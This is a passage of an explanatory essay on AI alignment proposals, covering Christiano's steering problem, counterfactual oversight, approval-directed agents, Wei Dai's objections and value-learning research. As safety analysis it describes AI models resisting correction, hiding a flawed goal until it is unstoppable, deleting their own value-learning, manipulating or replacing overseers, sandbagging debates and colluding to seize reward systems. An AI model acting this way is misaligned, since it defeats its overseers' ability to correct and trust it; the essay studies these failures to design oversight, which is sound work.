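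He called this solution "promising but unsatisfying". People can test it thoroughly and train the predictor directly on predictions that matter, but it needs a very powerful predictor. He wrote in *Human in counterfactual loop* that the predictor never needs superhuman ability, but in 2014 he had called accurate prediction of another person a superhuman skill. Predicting whether someone would object to a purchase is much easier than predicting everything they would do, which may explain the difference, but this does not make it easier to predict the conclusions of several days' thought.

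### Learning from examples and scores

The 2014 document's function learner is Hugh-level if, after any series of labelled examples, its guess at the next label is on average at least as good as Hugh's. In *Steps towards safe AI from online learning*, Christiano uses a learner that produces an output for each input and then receives a score between −1 and 1 instead of the correct label. Hugh can therefore teach it to give better answers than his own, as long as he recognizes them as better.

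But Hugh may not recognize them. If the learner proposes a design for a bridge, for example, Christiano lets Hugh ask the learner further questions before scoring it, such as whether the bridge would survive a flood or whether a cheaper design would work as well. The answers also need scores, so Hugh occasionally scores one in the same way, with help from answers one level further down. The levels are numbered down to zero, where Hugh judges alone. The machine runs this procedure for only a small share of its decisions, so Hugh has time to be thorough.

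Much then depends on how Hugh scores proposals. He can compare a proposal with the best alternative the learner can suggest, or have one copy of the learner attack another's argument. He can also wait to see whether the bridge stands up. Waiting is risky because the longer Hugh takes, the more likely it is that the highest-scoring plan will interfere with his scoring, for example by replacing him with someone easier to please. Christiano suggested having another AI help Hugh check early that a plan was safe, so that he could wait to see whether it was effective.

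### Learning by acting

Under the 2014 contract, a reinforcement learner is Hugh-level if, after any series of observations, it can expect to earn as much from then on as Hugh would, with later rewards counting for less. Christiano's post *Problem*, on safe AI from episodic reinforcement learning, divides the learner's life into episodes. The learner receives one reward in each episode, and the contract compares its total with what a fixed strategy would have earned. The gap is called regret:

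regret = total reward of the fixed strategy − total reward of the learner.

A human-level learner has low regret compared with a particular human. If Hugh would earn 0.7 in every episode, and the learner earns 0.4 in each of the first hundred and 0.7 after that, its total regret is 30 no matter how many more episodes follow. Over 100,000 episodes, that is about 0.04 per cent of what Hugh would earn.

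Christiano considered this case the most important. He thought any algorithm that performs well across many real-world environments could also perform well in episodes, which makes episodic learning "almost a non-assumption". On Arbital he concluded that a solution for reinforcement learners or supervised learners would imply a solution under essentially any other reasonable assumptions. The argument is plausible for performance. If every powerful AI can be used as a learner, a method that works for all learners works for every powerful AI. But the black box is defined only by the rewards it earns, and the argument fails if two learners with equally good records behave differently when it matters.

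Christiano assumes that the learner tries to do well in each episode separately, so it has no reason to accept a low reward in one episode to gain influence in a later one. In *Challenges for safe AI from RL*, he uses this assumption to design what he calls safety valves. The operators sometimes stage an argument in which one AI has to defend an obviously false claim but has more time or information than its opponent. If it wins, the operators have discovered a way to fool the judges, usually with little harm done, and can correct it. A learner that planned across episodes might lose on purpose and save the trick for a more valuable occasion. A good episodic learner will not do this often, because a simple change to its behaviour would then raise its total reward, which the stronger form of the contract rules out.

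Jessica Taylor, lead author of MIRI's machine learning agenda, later gave another reason for using episodes. A commenter on one of her posts asked whether episodes would stop an AI from considering long-term consequences, and where the rewards would come from, since an AI might manipulate a human who gave them out. Taylor answered that episodes provide many training examples, so researchers can use statistics to prove limits on a learner's errors. Long-term plans provide far too few examples of success or failure for such proofs. For rewards, she had in mind imitation of humans or one of Christiano's later designs. The commenter proposed a learner that remembers the state of the world from one period to the next and does as well as any fixed strategy in the long run, but agreed that it would take much too long to learn.

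Low regret also guarantees little about any single episode. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an irreversible disaster adds at most 1 to the regret, the same as any other worthless episode. Christiano acknowledged that his designs need one of three conditions to hold: errors are very small, errors come mostly at the beginning, or the world has no small set of "make or break" decisions.

Even when the contract holds, the learner looks for answers that get high scores, which may not be good ones. It could exploit Hugh's biases, threaten to retaliate for a low score or break into the computer that records the scores. Christiano's main defence is to have other AIs warn Hugh, which works only if it is easier to point out a weakness than to exploit it. He had not come across a possible error for which this was false, but that is weak evidence about machines more capable than humans.

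Christiano worried most that people might be unable to understand good plans, because an AI might think in concepts that have no human equivalent. People could still trust a plan if they understood the process that produced it. In the worst case, they would understand neither the plan nor the process, could not tell beforehand whether the plan was safe, and could not compete without using plans like it. Christiano thought this case was unlikely but had no compelling argument that it was. He called the design for learners "superficially plausible" and had little idea whether it would work. Even so, he found the steering problem as a whole much easier than he had expected.

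### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often wrote about AI and decision theory, was less optimistic. In a discussion under one of his own posts, he told Christiano that the designs seemed to need a superhuman box, since the AI has to model an overseer well enough to predict their considered judgments. That would make testing dangerous, because testers couldn't learn how safe the AI would eventually be from a weak box's useless answers, and a strong box might escape control because of a single bug. Dai preferred an AI built on an explicit algorithm for doing philosophy, if one was possible, because programmers could increase its power slowly and watch the results.

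Christiano replied that human-level or even weaker boxes might be enough. He asked Dai to imagine being the AI and working for a superintelligent alien with very different values. Dai could serve the alien quite well without understanding it in detail, by gathering resources, doing nothing the alien would find terrible, and leaving the alien in control of the resources.

Dai agreed, but only while he remained less capable than the alien. If the alien made him smarter, he might come to trust his own model of its values and act on a version that was subtly and disastrously wrong. His earlier good behaviour would have been poor evidence of how he would act then. Christiano answered that a smarter AI should make fewer mistakes of the kind that lower its score, and that an AI only slightly weaker could usually find flaws in the system itself first and warn people. He thought this would fail if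 the weaker AI was also behaving well in tests while planning to turn on its operators later. He saw no reason to expect that from the reinforcement learner, but conceded that it would happen with the question-answerer, a much worse failure than the harmless one he had predicted in his post.

Dai expected failures involving large amounts of computing power to be catastrophic and distrusted theoretical arguments that they would not be, though he had no specific flaw in mind. He thought only time pressure could justify switching such a system on. Christiano partly agreed, saying that without time pressure people should probably think for a very long time before using any AI. But he did not see why Dai's objection counted more against his own designs than against the alternatives.

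They also disagreed about how much safety would reduce an AI's productivity. Christiano guessed that a safe AI would be about 1 per cent less productive than a reckless one. Dai thought that explaining an improvement to a cautious overseer could easily take more work than inventing it. Christiano pointed out that the overseer would rarely ask for an explanation. If a check takes a hundred times as much work as the project but happens once in 10,000 projects, it adds 1 per cent to the average work per project. Dai objected that the AI would still have to predict the overseer's judgment every time. Christiano thought the AI could usually take a good action without preparing a defence, and work out the arguments only if someone asked for them. He accepted that this works only if the AI can justify good plans. If no argument for the best plan could persuade the overseer, the AI could not use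 it.

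## Why the question does not begin with human values

All of Christiano's designs take their standard of right action from people, by predicting what someone would say or by asking them for scores, rather than from a statement of what people value. But *The steering problem* lists value specification first among possible approaches, describing it as building goal-directed agents that want to be useful or share their creators' goals. The question also allows this approach, because a program that contained a correct account of human values and acted on it well would be a satisfactory replacement for Hugh.

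Christiano thought it more promising to specify how a machine should learn which outcomes are good than to write an account of human values by hand, which he did not expect anyone to do. He listed existing research on the learning approach, but worried about how hard it would be and what would happen if people nearly succeeded.

### Almost the right goal

Christiano thought the two main difficulties were stating the goal in a language a machine can use and building an agent that reliably pursues it. An agent may seem to pursue one goal under familiar conditions but turn out to have been pursuing another.

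An almost-correct goal creates a further problem. Christiano wrote that an agent with such a goal works at cross-purposes to its creator and has a motive to avoid revealing the error. Suppose conference organizers give an AI a goal that covers everything they care about except privacy. The AI works out that it could arrange better introductions by reading everyone's email, but that the organizers would object and correct its goal, which would make the introductions worse. Its best plan under its current goal is to say nothing until nobody can stop it. Programmers normally find bugs by running a program and watching it fail, but that wouldn't work here because the AI would behave well while they watched.

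The same thing can happen to a machine that is still learning its values. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines one that currently gives a high rating to a world full of cheap mechanical dolls that imitate happiness. The machine predicts that more training would lower this rating and lead it to build fewer dolls. If it always takes the action with the highest rating and can delete the part of itself that learns, it will delete that part.

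Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought learning values was quite different from learning facts, because a machine that is learning values already has some, and they affect how willing it is to learn others and how likely it is to manipulate the process (*Motivated Value Selection*, 2015). He reported a full solution for agents that assign probabilities to many possible goals, but thought this might be too restrictive. Soares and Fallenstein had been less hopeful about agents that are uncertain about morality, because if the framework for handling that uncertainty is flawed, the agent still has a reason to resist changes to it.

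The near-miss argument applies to agents that choose actions for their long-term effects and understand that people might change them. It applies much less to a program that answers one question and stops. Christiano therefore suggested looking for agents that "fail gracefully", meaning they accept correction even when their goals are wrong, or agents whose reasoning engineers can read. As an alternative, he suggested building systems with no explicit goal, such as an agent that takes whatever action its overseer would rate highest. He expected these systems to be much easier to make safe, but probably harder to make powerful.

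### The case for specifying values

MIRI's researchers knew about these dangers but still thought somebody had to solve the problem, mainly because a machine can be reliable and easy to correct without doing anything good. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a superintelligent system that tries to cure cancer by stealing resources, covering the countryside with laboratories and kidnapping test subjects. Making the system clever enough to understand what its operators meant would not solve this, because it could understand their intent without acting on it, just as people know that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction and still use contraceptives.

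Programmers also can't start with a rough goal and patch it. Soares discusses a proposal much like Yudkowsky's example of the smiles. In 2001, Bill Hibbard suggested building an AI to produce as much happiness as possible, as judged by a program trained to recognize happy faces and voices. Soares considers three quantities: how many human-shaped things look happy, how big they are, and how much they matter morally. In ordinary life, nearly all of them are people, who are roughly two metres tall and matter a great deal. But the goal depends only on the number, and a fixed supply of material yields the most things if each is tiny and easy to make, like a doll. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw. A machine that maximizes a few of the things people care about will often push the others to extremes. If the programmers forbid dolls, it may drug people instead, and if they forbid drugs, it may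 stimulate people's brains.

So the goal has to cover everything that matters, and the only realistic way to get such a goal is to have the machine learn it. Programs already learn to recognize cats from examples, but Soares did not think that learning values would be as easy. He retold a well-known parable about a program trained to spot tanks hidden among trees. Its makers had photographed the tanks on a cloudy day and the empty woods on a sunny one, so the program learned to recognize the weather instead. A machine that learns values would have to notice when its examples fit more than one interpretation and ask which is right. Because its operators' patience is limited, it would also have to ask important questions, such as whether happy-looking people need to have brains, before less important ones about things like wind.

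A program can also learn from people's behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), it observes what someone does and looks for a reward that would explain it. If a cyclist regularly rides an extra five minutes to avoid a busy road, the program may infer how much she dislikes traffic. It can then plan a route for her in a town where she has never ridden, which it could not do by just repeating her past turns.

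Soares and Fallenstein called IRL a good start, but its usual form had a serious limitation because it describes what people want in terms of what they observe. In Soares's example, an operator asks a machine to take a friend into hiding. The machine could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well, and spend the savings on improving the operator's life. The operator would observe a better life in the second case, but would be horrified to learn the truth.

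Soares concluded that other precautions exist to prevent disaster, whereas value learning "could enable success". This argument is strong because a program that replaces Hugh has to choose well without supervision, so something in it has to separate better outcomes from worse ones. Christiano's designs arguably learn values too, since they predict what people would approve of. But they use the prediction to settle the decision at hand, while a value learner extracts a goal and then pursues it by any means the goal allows. The near-miss argument applies most directly to value learners.

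Alex Turner later criticized value specification more broadly. He objected to the plan of capturing what people want in a formula, using the formula to train an AI, and getting the AI to care about nothing else. In its summary, *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, writes that every step contains either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.

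### Defining the good through deliberation

Christiano had once tried to specify values himself, using a method Bostrom calls indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *indirect normativity* defines this as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance as whatever a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The idea was already familiar among people close to MIRI. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm argued that human values are hard to specify and recommended theories based on what people would prefer under ideal conditions.

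Most such proposals were informal. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to make one precise. His definition starts with an emulation of a person, a simulation detailed enough to think as that person does. It places the emulation in an imaginary environment with enormous resources and lets it deliberate until it settles on a set of values. Those values are the AI's goal. The programmer doesn't need to know what they are, because the procedure defines them.

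Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that was "not terrible", meaning that it does not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursues it without restrictions. The precision was still useful because critics could point to the exact step they thought would fail.

Christiano's 2012 proposal uses an imaginary deliberation to produce a complete goal, which the machine then pursues. His later question-answering design uses such a deliberation to answer one question at a time. A mistaken answer can still be disastrous, but it does not give the machine a lasting goal to defend.

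Soares cited Christiano's work as one way a system could perhaps safely work out what its operators would want on reflection. He also described a danger in having a machine search for the most persuasive moral arguments as a shortcut to simulating years of thought. Arguments that persuade intelligent, sceptical people are often valid, but a superintelligent search may find invalid arguments that are almost irresistible, including some that might cause religious conversions or psychotic breakdowns. Asking people to label the bad arguments would not help much, because anyone who reads a sufficiently persuasive invalid argument will label it valid.

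### Two ways to find a mistake

All this work depends on saying when a person's judgment is wrong. One way is to treat the person, rather than the AI, as a black box. A judgment then counts as a mistake if the person would revise it after enough reflection. On Arbital, Christiano contrasts this with a "white box" treatment, which involves examining the process that produced the judgment, comparing it with the facts, and finding where it went wrong.

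A hand of poker from Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows how they differ. Alice holds two kings, which give her a full house with the shared cards on the table. Only one of the 990 pairs of cards Bob could hold, the last two tens, would beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards.

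She may want the money, in which case she estimated her chances from the cards and called because she expected to win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, in which case she estimated her chances from his behaviour and called because she expected to lose. Her action is the same either way, although the two goals are opposites.

Suppose that Bob does have the tens. Under the black-box treatment, whether Alice made a mistake depends on what she would say after seeing his cards and thinking it over. If she wanted the money, she would say that she should have folded. If she wanted to lose, she would stand by her decision, unless she was too embarrassed to admit it. In that case she would also say that she should have folded, and the black-box treatment would count her success as a mistake. Letting her answer in private might help, but the verdict would still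 depend on what she was willing to say.

The white-box treatment examines Alice's reasoning instead. If she wanted the money, her reasoning contained too high an estimate of her chance of winning. If she wanted to lose, her low estimate was correct and the call did what she intended, whatever she says later. This works only if the investigator can tell which part of her reasoning is the estimate. Armstrong and Mindermann write her reasoning as a short program in which the estimate has a name, but nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain in this way.

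Christiano found the white-box treatment more appealing. A machine using the black-box treatment might "know" that its overseer is making a mistake and still not care. A white-box method might also yield motives simpler than the person who has them, and it could be tested on people who refuse to cooperate. But he did not see how to make it work, even in principle. He did not know what kind of algorithm could classify a particular remark as an error, even given a perfect model of a person and unlimited time, and he left this as an open problem.

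*New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* describes a later attempt to specify human values. The proposal starts with mathematical models of the world and of the adult human brains in it, derives a rational utility function from each brain, and combines these functions into a single goal for an AI. Most of the difficulty Christiano described is in deriving the utility function from a brain.

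### The easy version of the problem

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano explains why observing people may not be enough to infer their values. He calls the approach a particularly promising angle on AI safety, because researchers can already build systems that watch a user, infer what the user wants and help with it. Building them would also show whether people's ability to control AI was falling behind their ability to build it. But he thinks the approach relies on the optimistic assumption that a person is an imperfect rational agent whose real values can be separated from the imperfections.

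To isolate that assumption, he removes every practical obstacle. The AI has unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. Its task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano thought that researchers had made very little headway even on this. His argument has five steps:

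1. A perfectly accurate model of a person lets an AI do exactly what the person would do, and no better.
2. Many important uses of AI require better decisions than the available experts can make.
3. To improve on a person, the AI must keep some of the person's behaviour and discard the rest, so it needs a model of which decisions are mistakes.
4. Accuracy cannot show whether a model of mistakes is right. Two models may predict the same behaviour and disagree about which parts of it are errors.
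5. Existing models of error are far too simple. They typically treat people as rational agents whose choices are slightly random, whereas real decisions come out of a tangle of processes shaped by evolution.

Christiano thought a realistic model of human error would probably be no easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. Cognitive scientists might eventually produce one, but he thought they were more likely to find that the question was not well defined. A scientist trying to work out what the human brain is optimizing might well conclude "reproductive success", which nobody wants an AI to maximize.

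The argument depends mainly on the fourth step, which also explains why ordinary progress in AI does not obviously help. Better learning programs make better predictions, but the argument already assumes perfect ones. The argument is weaker for narrow tasks. When someone is driving, it is reasonable to assume that they want to arrive safely and that most of their errors are small. Christiano accepted that IRL works for driving, but doubted that it would work for designing a city or running a company. He also allowed that a method built from such simple cases might solve the whole problem, and might not be very complicated.

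When Rohin Shah republished the post in a series on value learning, one reader suggested that if a person's preferences are unclear, the AI could protect the person's ability to choose, even if that meant satisfying those preferences less fully. This would make errors less harmful, but the AI would still have to recognize which preferences were unclear, and mistakes it was confident about would go unnoticed.

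### Behaviour fits any goal

Armstrong and Mindermann later proved a version of the fourth step. They describe a person with two unknowns. One is a reward function, R, which measures what the person wants. The other is a planner, p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. If π is everything the person would do in every situation, an explanation of the person is any pair for which

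p(R) = π.

Suppose a woman always chooses tea over coffee. She may prefer tea and choose well, prefer coffee and always choose what she likes least, or have no preference and drink tea out of habit. All three explanations predict her behaviour perfectly, and the same three are available for any behaviour. For every possible reward function, there is some planner that would produce the observed behaviour from it.

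Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations that scientists usually rely on in such cases, does not solve this problem. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Given any explanation that fits, a program can run p on R to recover π, then add a few lines encoding "she wants to do whatever she does". The strange explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one.

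The reversed explanation is even more awkward. Let −p be a planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

A person who pursues reward function R with planner p behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite (−R) and gets everything backwards (−p), because the two minus signs cancel. The second description is hardly longer than the first, so an AI that relied on simplicity alone could not tell a person's values from their exact negative. The possible losses are also large, because whatever the AI does, its result is at least half as bad as the worst possible result under some reward function that fits the evidence.

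The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since any explanation can be short in a contrived one. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation of a person is longer than the strange ones, because it would have to include many details about biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

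One objection to the result is that the strange explanations contain the human policy π, and the shortest way to write π may be to write the true planner and the true reward. A search for short programs would then find the sensible explanation first. This could be right, but human behaviour may have a shorter description that does not mention goals. The sensible explanation also has to say which actions are mistakes, and there may be no simple way to infer that from behaviour.

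The other reply is that the argument proves too much, since anyone could insert two cancelling minus signs into a theory of physics, yet Occam's razor works well in physics. The best answer is that physicists use it to make predictions, which the cancelling signs leave unchanged. According to *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, the purpose of attributing preferences to people here is to satisfy those preferences, which is different from predicting behavior. If an AI takes R out of the explanation and pursues it, the sign of R determines whether the AI helps or does harm.

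Armstrong and Mindermann did not think the problem was hopeless. People often agree about what others want, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, and designers could try to build these "normative assumptions" into a machine. Their result supports Christiano's claim that data alone are not enough, but leaves open whether adding a few well-chosen assumptions would be. The black-box treatment also needs a normative assumption, that what a person concludes after reflection is correct. This may be less secure than it sounds, because Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when the questions come in a different order.

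The paper also gives the near-miss argument a numerical form. Suppose that an AI is 95 per cent sure that a person's real values are the ones they have now, and gives a 5 per cent chance to the theory that their real values are whatever they act on, even after someone has manipulated them. If it leaves the person alone, it expects a score of 0.60 on either theory. If it manipulates them into wanting something very easy to provide, it scores 1.00 on the second theory and, say, 0.59 on the first. Its expected score is then

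0.05 × 1.00 + 0.95 × 0.59 ≈ 0.61,

so it manipulates the person, although it is nearly certain that this makes things worse. The figures are invented, but the paper argues that a suitable easy goal is very plausible.

### Can the deepest questions wait?

On Arbital, Christiano describes his designs as "in some sense an evasion" of questions such as what people really want and which standards of reasoning they should ultimately accept. He thought there was a good chance of evading these questions for now and returning to them once they seemed less exotic. An AI can run a conference, or even help with research, without a final theory of the good, but it must not take away its users' chance to work one out later.

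Christiano took a similar position on decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. In *Indirect decision theory*, he defined how good a world is by what he would think of it after idealized reflection, and said he was not yet convinced that people can't delegate decision theory to an AI. He did see one good reason to study it sooner. Maximizing the value of the resulting world might be a very useful principle to organize a system around, and he was not sure that rating actions directly would be a satisfactory substitute.

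Soares and Fallenstein were more cautious about delegation. They were happy to leave computer vision to machines, because an AI with almost any goal has a reason to see better. But they thought it risky to delegate a crucial task before understanding exactly what the task is. Before probability theory, for example, it would have been very hard to ask a machine for good ways to revise one's confidence in a claim, or to recognize a good answer. Questions about values seem at least as hard to delegate. Christiano could point out that Soares and Fallenstein also expected early AI systems to do some of the remaining research, if people could trust them enough. The two sides then disagree about how much people need to understand before that trust is reasonable, and Soares's irresistible arguments are a reason to think that checking the machine's conclusions afterwards may not be enough.

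Some of the questions cannot be postponed. Anyone who builds a machine that defers to human reflection has to decide whose reflection counts. Soares asked about children, animals, future people and people who have died. He also expected that the first superintelligent systems might belong to a very small group. If the designers leave these questions for later, the people who control the machine will decide when to return to them.

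## Why the answers came to rely on oversight

Hugh, the human benchmark in *The steering problem*, can "work without oversight", yet almost every design Christiano proposed in response has people overseeing machines. This seems to defeat the purpose, since a program that needs a supervisor is less useful than Hugh.

The puzzle arises because "oversight" can mean two things. One is approving every action, like a passenger who has to agree to each turn a driver makes. The other is testing, like an examiner who watches a learner drive and then decides whether she may drive alone. The examiner's judgment settles what counts as driving well and affects how the learner prepares, but it doesn't slow down her later journeys. Christiano's benchmark rules out requiring approval for every action, but his designs rely on testing, which he wants to continue without warning for as long as the system is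 in use.

### A million overseers

One possible answer to the steering problem is to leave every decision to people and use machines only as assistants. Christiano thought this was appropriate for fairly limited systems, but he had three objections to making it permanent.

Having people oversee every decision a machine makes would cost too much. If machines are far cheaper to run than people are to employ, human attention becomes the main expense. Christiano asked readers to imagine a million people overseeing a billion or a trillion human-level machines. With a billion machines, each person is responsible for 1,000 of them, so each machine gets about 29 seconds of attention in an eight-hour day. With a trillion, each gets about 0.03 seconds. Even 29 seconds is enough only for a machine that makes very few decisions, since one that makes a thousand a day would get about 0.03 seconds for each.

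Having people oversee each decision would also be too slow. Christiano's example is engineers overseeing the handling of individual Google searches. More engineers could oversee more searches at once, but each search would still have to wait for someone to read it.

Finally, the overseers might not understand what they were approving, like a physics undergraduate in charge of a team of world-class physicists. The undergraduate can approve everything, which is not really oversight, or reject whatever seems obscure, which wastes most of the team's ability.

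These problems are especially severe when machines have to decide how to think. Before a machine can propose a conference timetable, it has to choose which past programmes to study, whom to ask for advice and when to stop looking. Christiano raised this as an objection to systems that only answer questions or propose plans. If people had to supervise every step of making a plan, the system would be less useful than a black box that produced good plans.

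Christiano thought people might be able to stay involved in all important automation, but that their involvement would become a serious bottleneck. Unless organizations coordinated and accepted short-term losses, the more autonomous ones would probably outcompete the rest. This prediction assumes the machines are reliable enough that removing their supervisors saves money. A bank, for example, will keep its supervisors if unsupervised errors would cost it more than it would save in wages.

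### Judging a few decisions to guide the rest

Christiano answered the first two objections with the arrangement in *Human in counterfactual loop*, where a machine consults a person about a tiny random share of its decisions and predicts the person's judgment for all of them. The amount of human input needed then depends on how many examples the machine needs to predict well, rather than on how many decisions it makes. Similar machines can also share the examples.

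Suppose each of the trillion machines makes a thousand decisions a day. Each of the million overseers is then responsible for a billion decisions, and could choose ten at random and spend 48 minutes on each. Together the overseers would produce ten million careful judgments a day for the machines to learn from. Speed is no longer a difficulty either, because a judgment can arrive long after the machine has acted. The design still needs people, but Christiano assumed on Arbital only that a modest amount of human labour would be available, and he was not trying to build an AI that could reconstruct civilization after an apocalypse.

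In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano argues that counterfactual oversight is a stricter version of what engineers already do. Engineers normally collect examples, label them, train a system and put it to use. The system may then fail because the world changes, or because the examples contain an accidental pattern, like the sunny and cloudy photographs in the tank story. Christiano's version keeps drawing new examples from the machine's real work, choosing them only after the machine has made its decision. If the learner cannot predict which decisions people will check, the cases it trains on cannot differ noticeably from the rest. A tank detector that relied on the weather would be penalized as soon as someone checked a photograph of a tank in the sun.

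Such a guarantee covers typical decisions much better than rare ones. If only 1,000 of the machines' daily decisions were of some dangerous kind, overseers who checked one decision in 100 million would expect to see a dangerous one about every 270 years. The machine would have to work out from other evidence that people would object. Christiano was optimistic that it could do this in the worst cases, writing in Arbital's *Act based agents* that "only the vaguest understanding of humans" is enough to guess that they would not approve of being killed. The machine would have to guess better to avoid subtler disasters, such as a purchase that slowly ruins a competitor's water supply.

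Counterfactual oversight changed Christiano's mind about training by humans. He had expected that such training could only supply information to a sophisticated AI whose goals came from elsewhere, and could not be part of the definition of correct behaviour. He wrote that counterfactual oversight largely removed the narrow versions of this concern, though many related issues remained open. He became confident in human judgment only when he found a way to meet both of the steering problem's conditions, which were that a program be useful without a stated goal and without constant supervision.

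### The argument in steps

Checking a random sample does nothing for the physics undergraduate, who may not understand the physicists' work however few pages they submit. Much of Christiano's later effort went into this remaining objection. His reasons are spread over several posts, but a reconstruction of the argument that connects them might run as follows:

1. The powerful ability that engineers are most likely to have is a machine that learns to get good feedback.
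2. Nobody can write a formula for usefulness, so a formula cannot supply the feedback.
3. People can judge whether behaviour is useful, so they can supply it.
4. A machine that learns from people's judgments will be only as good as those judgments.
5. Machines will eventually do things that unaided people cannot judge, but people could judge them with help from other machines.

Anyone who wants useful machines therefore has to strengthen the judge, and keep doing so as the machines improve.

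Christiano was betting that engineers would have learning machines. He thought the bet was fairly safe because he expected a solution for learners to work for other kinds of AI too. In an exchange on Arbital, he wrote that it seemed natural to make sure researchers could treat every problem as a learning problem before they solved particular ones by hand. Yudkowsky replied that his main worry was whether anyone could test their disagreement before mistakes became critical. Companies now train language models partly on human ratings, so Christiano's forecast has done well, but this doesn't settle whether such training is safe.

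A machine might learn a goal that nobody can write down, so the lack of a formula is not enough on its own to justify oversight. Christiano also needs his arguments that a nearly correct goal is dangerous and that behaviour alone does not reveal what people value. His position still allows some value learning. He calls agents "act-based" if they do what their users would do, would approve of, or want in the short term as a means to something else. For example, a machine can learn that its user wants a quiet room this afternoon without learning what the user ultimately cares about.

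In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano uses an example from his own programming to illustrate the claim that people can judge behaviour. He had written a function that used a simple rule to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation, and it performed poorly. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his label, and the model could have asked for more examples when it was unsure. This would have worked because he could recognize the better method in particular cases without knowing a general rule. But people cannot always recognize good behaviour. A chess machine should make moves that are actually good, and an ordinary player may not be able to tell which those are.

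### Working for a reward

A machine that learns from judgments may fall short of what people want even when the judge is competent. Christiano approached this problem by considering how people delegate work. People spend their days on projects they do not care about in return for money, recognition or satisfaction, and a reinforcement learner could likewise choose good conference talks solely because it was rewarded for doing so.

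Christiano saw three problems with this, all familiar to anyone who has managed people. He expected them to get considerably worse as machines became more powerful and numerous. The machine has a reason to do good work only where someone can verify it, and verification may take a lot of resources. Unless the verification is extremely thorough or the task is very simple, what the organizers evaluate will also differ from what they want, and the machine will maximize what they evaluate. A machine with a lot of freedom may also find other ways to get the reward, depending on how the organizers deliver it.

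Explaining the task in ordinary language would not solve the problem, because a capable machine would use its understanding to predict when the organizers would reward it. Christiano wanted a machine that shared people's concepts closely enough that a programmer could use them in instructions. A program could then include the line "choose talks that will start useful arguments," and the machine would carry it out as intended.

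He listed several ways to manage such a machine. Designers could divide the system into parts with different values and little freedom, randomly audit its work, automate the audits, and audit the auditors. They could also use agents that plan only a short way ahead or are extremely risk-averse.

Suppose a human contractor gains 1 unit from each piece of faked work. An inspector checks a random 1 per cent of the work, and a check exposes a fake half the time. The contractor then has a 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 chance of being fined for each fake, so faking is profitable if the fine is less than 200 units.

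By contrast, a machine that predicts what an overseer would say if consulted aims for the judgment it would receive in a check, so it gains nothing from going unchecked. Rare checks may slow its learning, but they do not weaken its incentive to do well in a check. The share of fakes that a check misses matters as much as before, and organizers can reduce it only by getting a better inspector.

Christiano thought a full solution would probably combine agents with different values in a system of checks and balances. For example, one machine could choose the talks while another earned rewards for exposing bad choices. The organizers would then only need to understand the criticisms. But the two machines might collude by reporting that all was well and sharing the rewards.

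One defence against collusion between machines is to make their interactions nearly zero-sum, so that one loses whatever the other gains. Another is to employ more agents to look for signs of collusion. Both defences can fail. The interaction is zero-sum only while the organizers control the rewards, and two machines that could take over the reward system together would both benefit. The additional agents might also join the collusion. Christiano wrote that collusion "remains a serious obstacle" and that nobody had a compelling proposal for combining the tools.

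He compared the problem to mechanism design, the branch of economics in which economists look for rules that lead self-interested people to produce a desired result. He expected some of its ideas to be useful but thought the details, and apparently the tools, were quite different. Even a partial solution might be worth having, because people could use the resulting machines to look for a better one.

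### From imitation to approval

Audits and rival agents are ways to contain a machine that pursues reward. Christiano also looked for machines that had no explicit goal. The simplest predicts what a helpful human would do and does it. But it can never be more useful than that human, and small errors in its predictions may make it much less useful.

An approval-directed agent avoids some of this. In Christiano's example, an agent called Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action if he thought about it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Hugh no longer has to think of the action himself. He might never have thought of replacing the opening lecture with a debate between two rivals, but he can see it's a good idea when Arthur considers it.

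Hugh's judgment still limits Arthur, because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them. Christiano expected this limit to be higher than it sounds, for several reasons. Most of Hugh's ratings are hypothetical, so we can imagine him thinking for longer than any real project would allow, with powerful computers, many assistants and hindsight. Hugh can also rate very small steps. If Arthur plays chess, Hugh can rate each choice of which line to examine next instead of the final move. If the system made billions of these choices a second, each with careful thought, it could play far better than Hugh.

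Arthur's choices depend on how Hugh assigns ratings. Suppose Arthur is driving towards a bridge he thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking a detour has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh could instead rate the outcomes by how good they are, with 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for a detour and 0 for a collapse. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour now has 0.995, so Arthur takes it. Christiano also suggested that Hugh rate crossing highly only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe.

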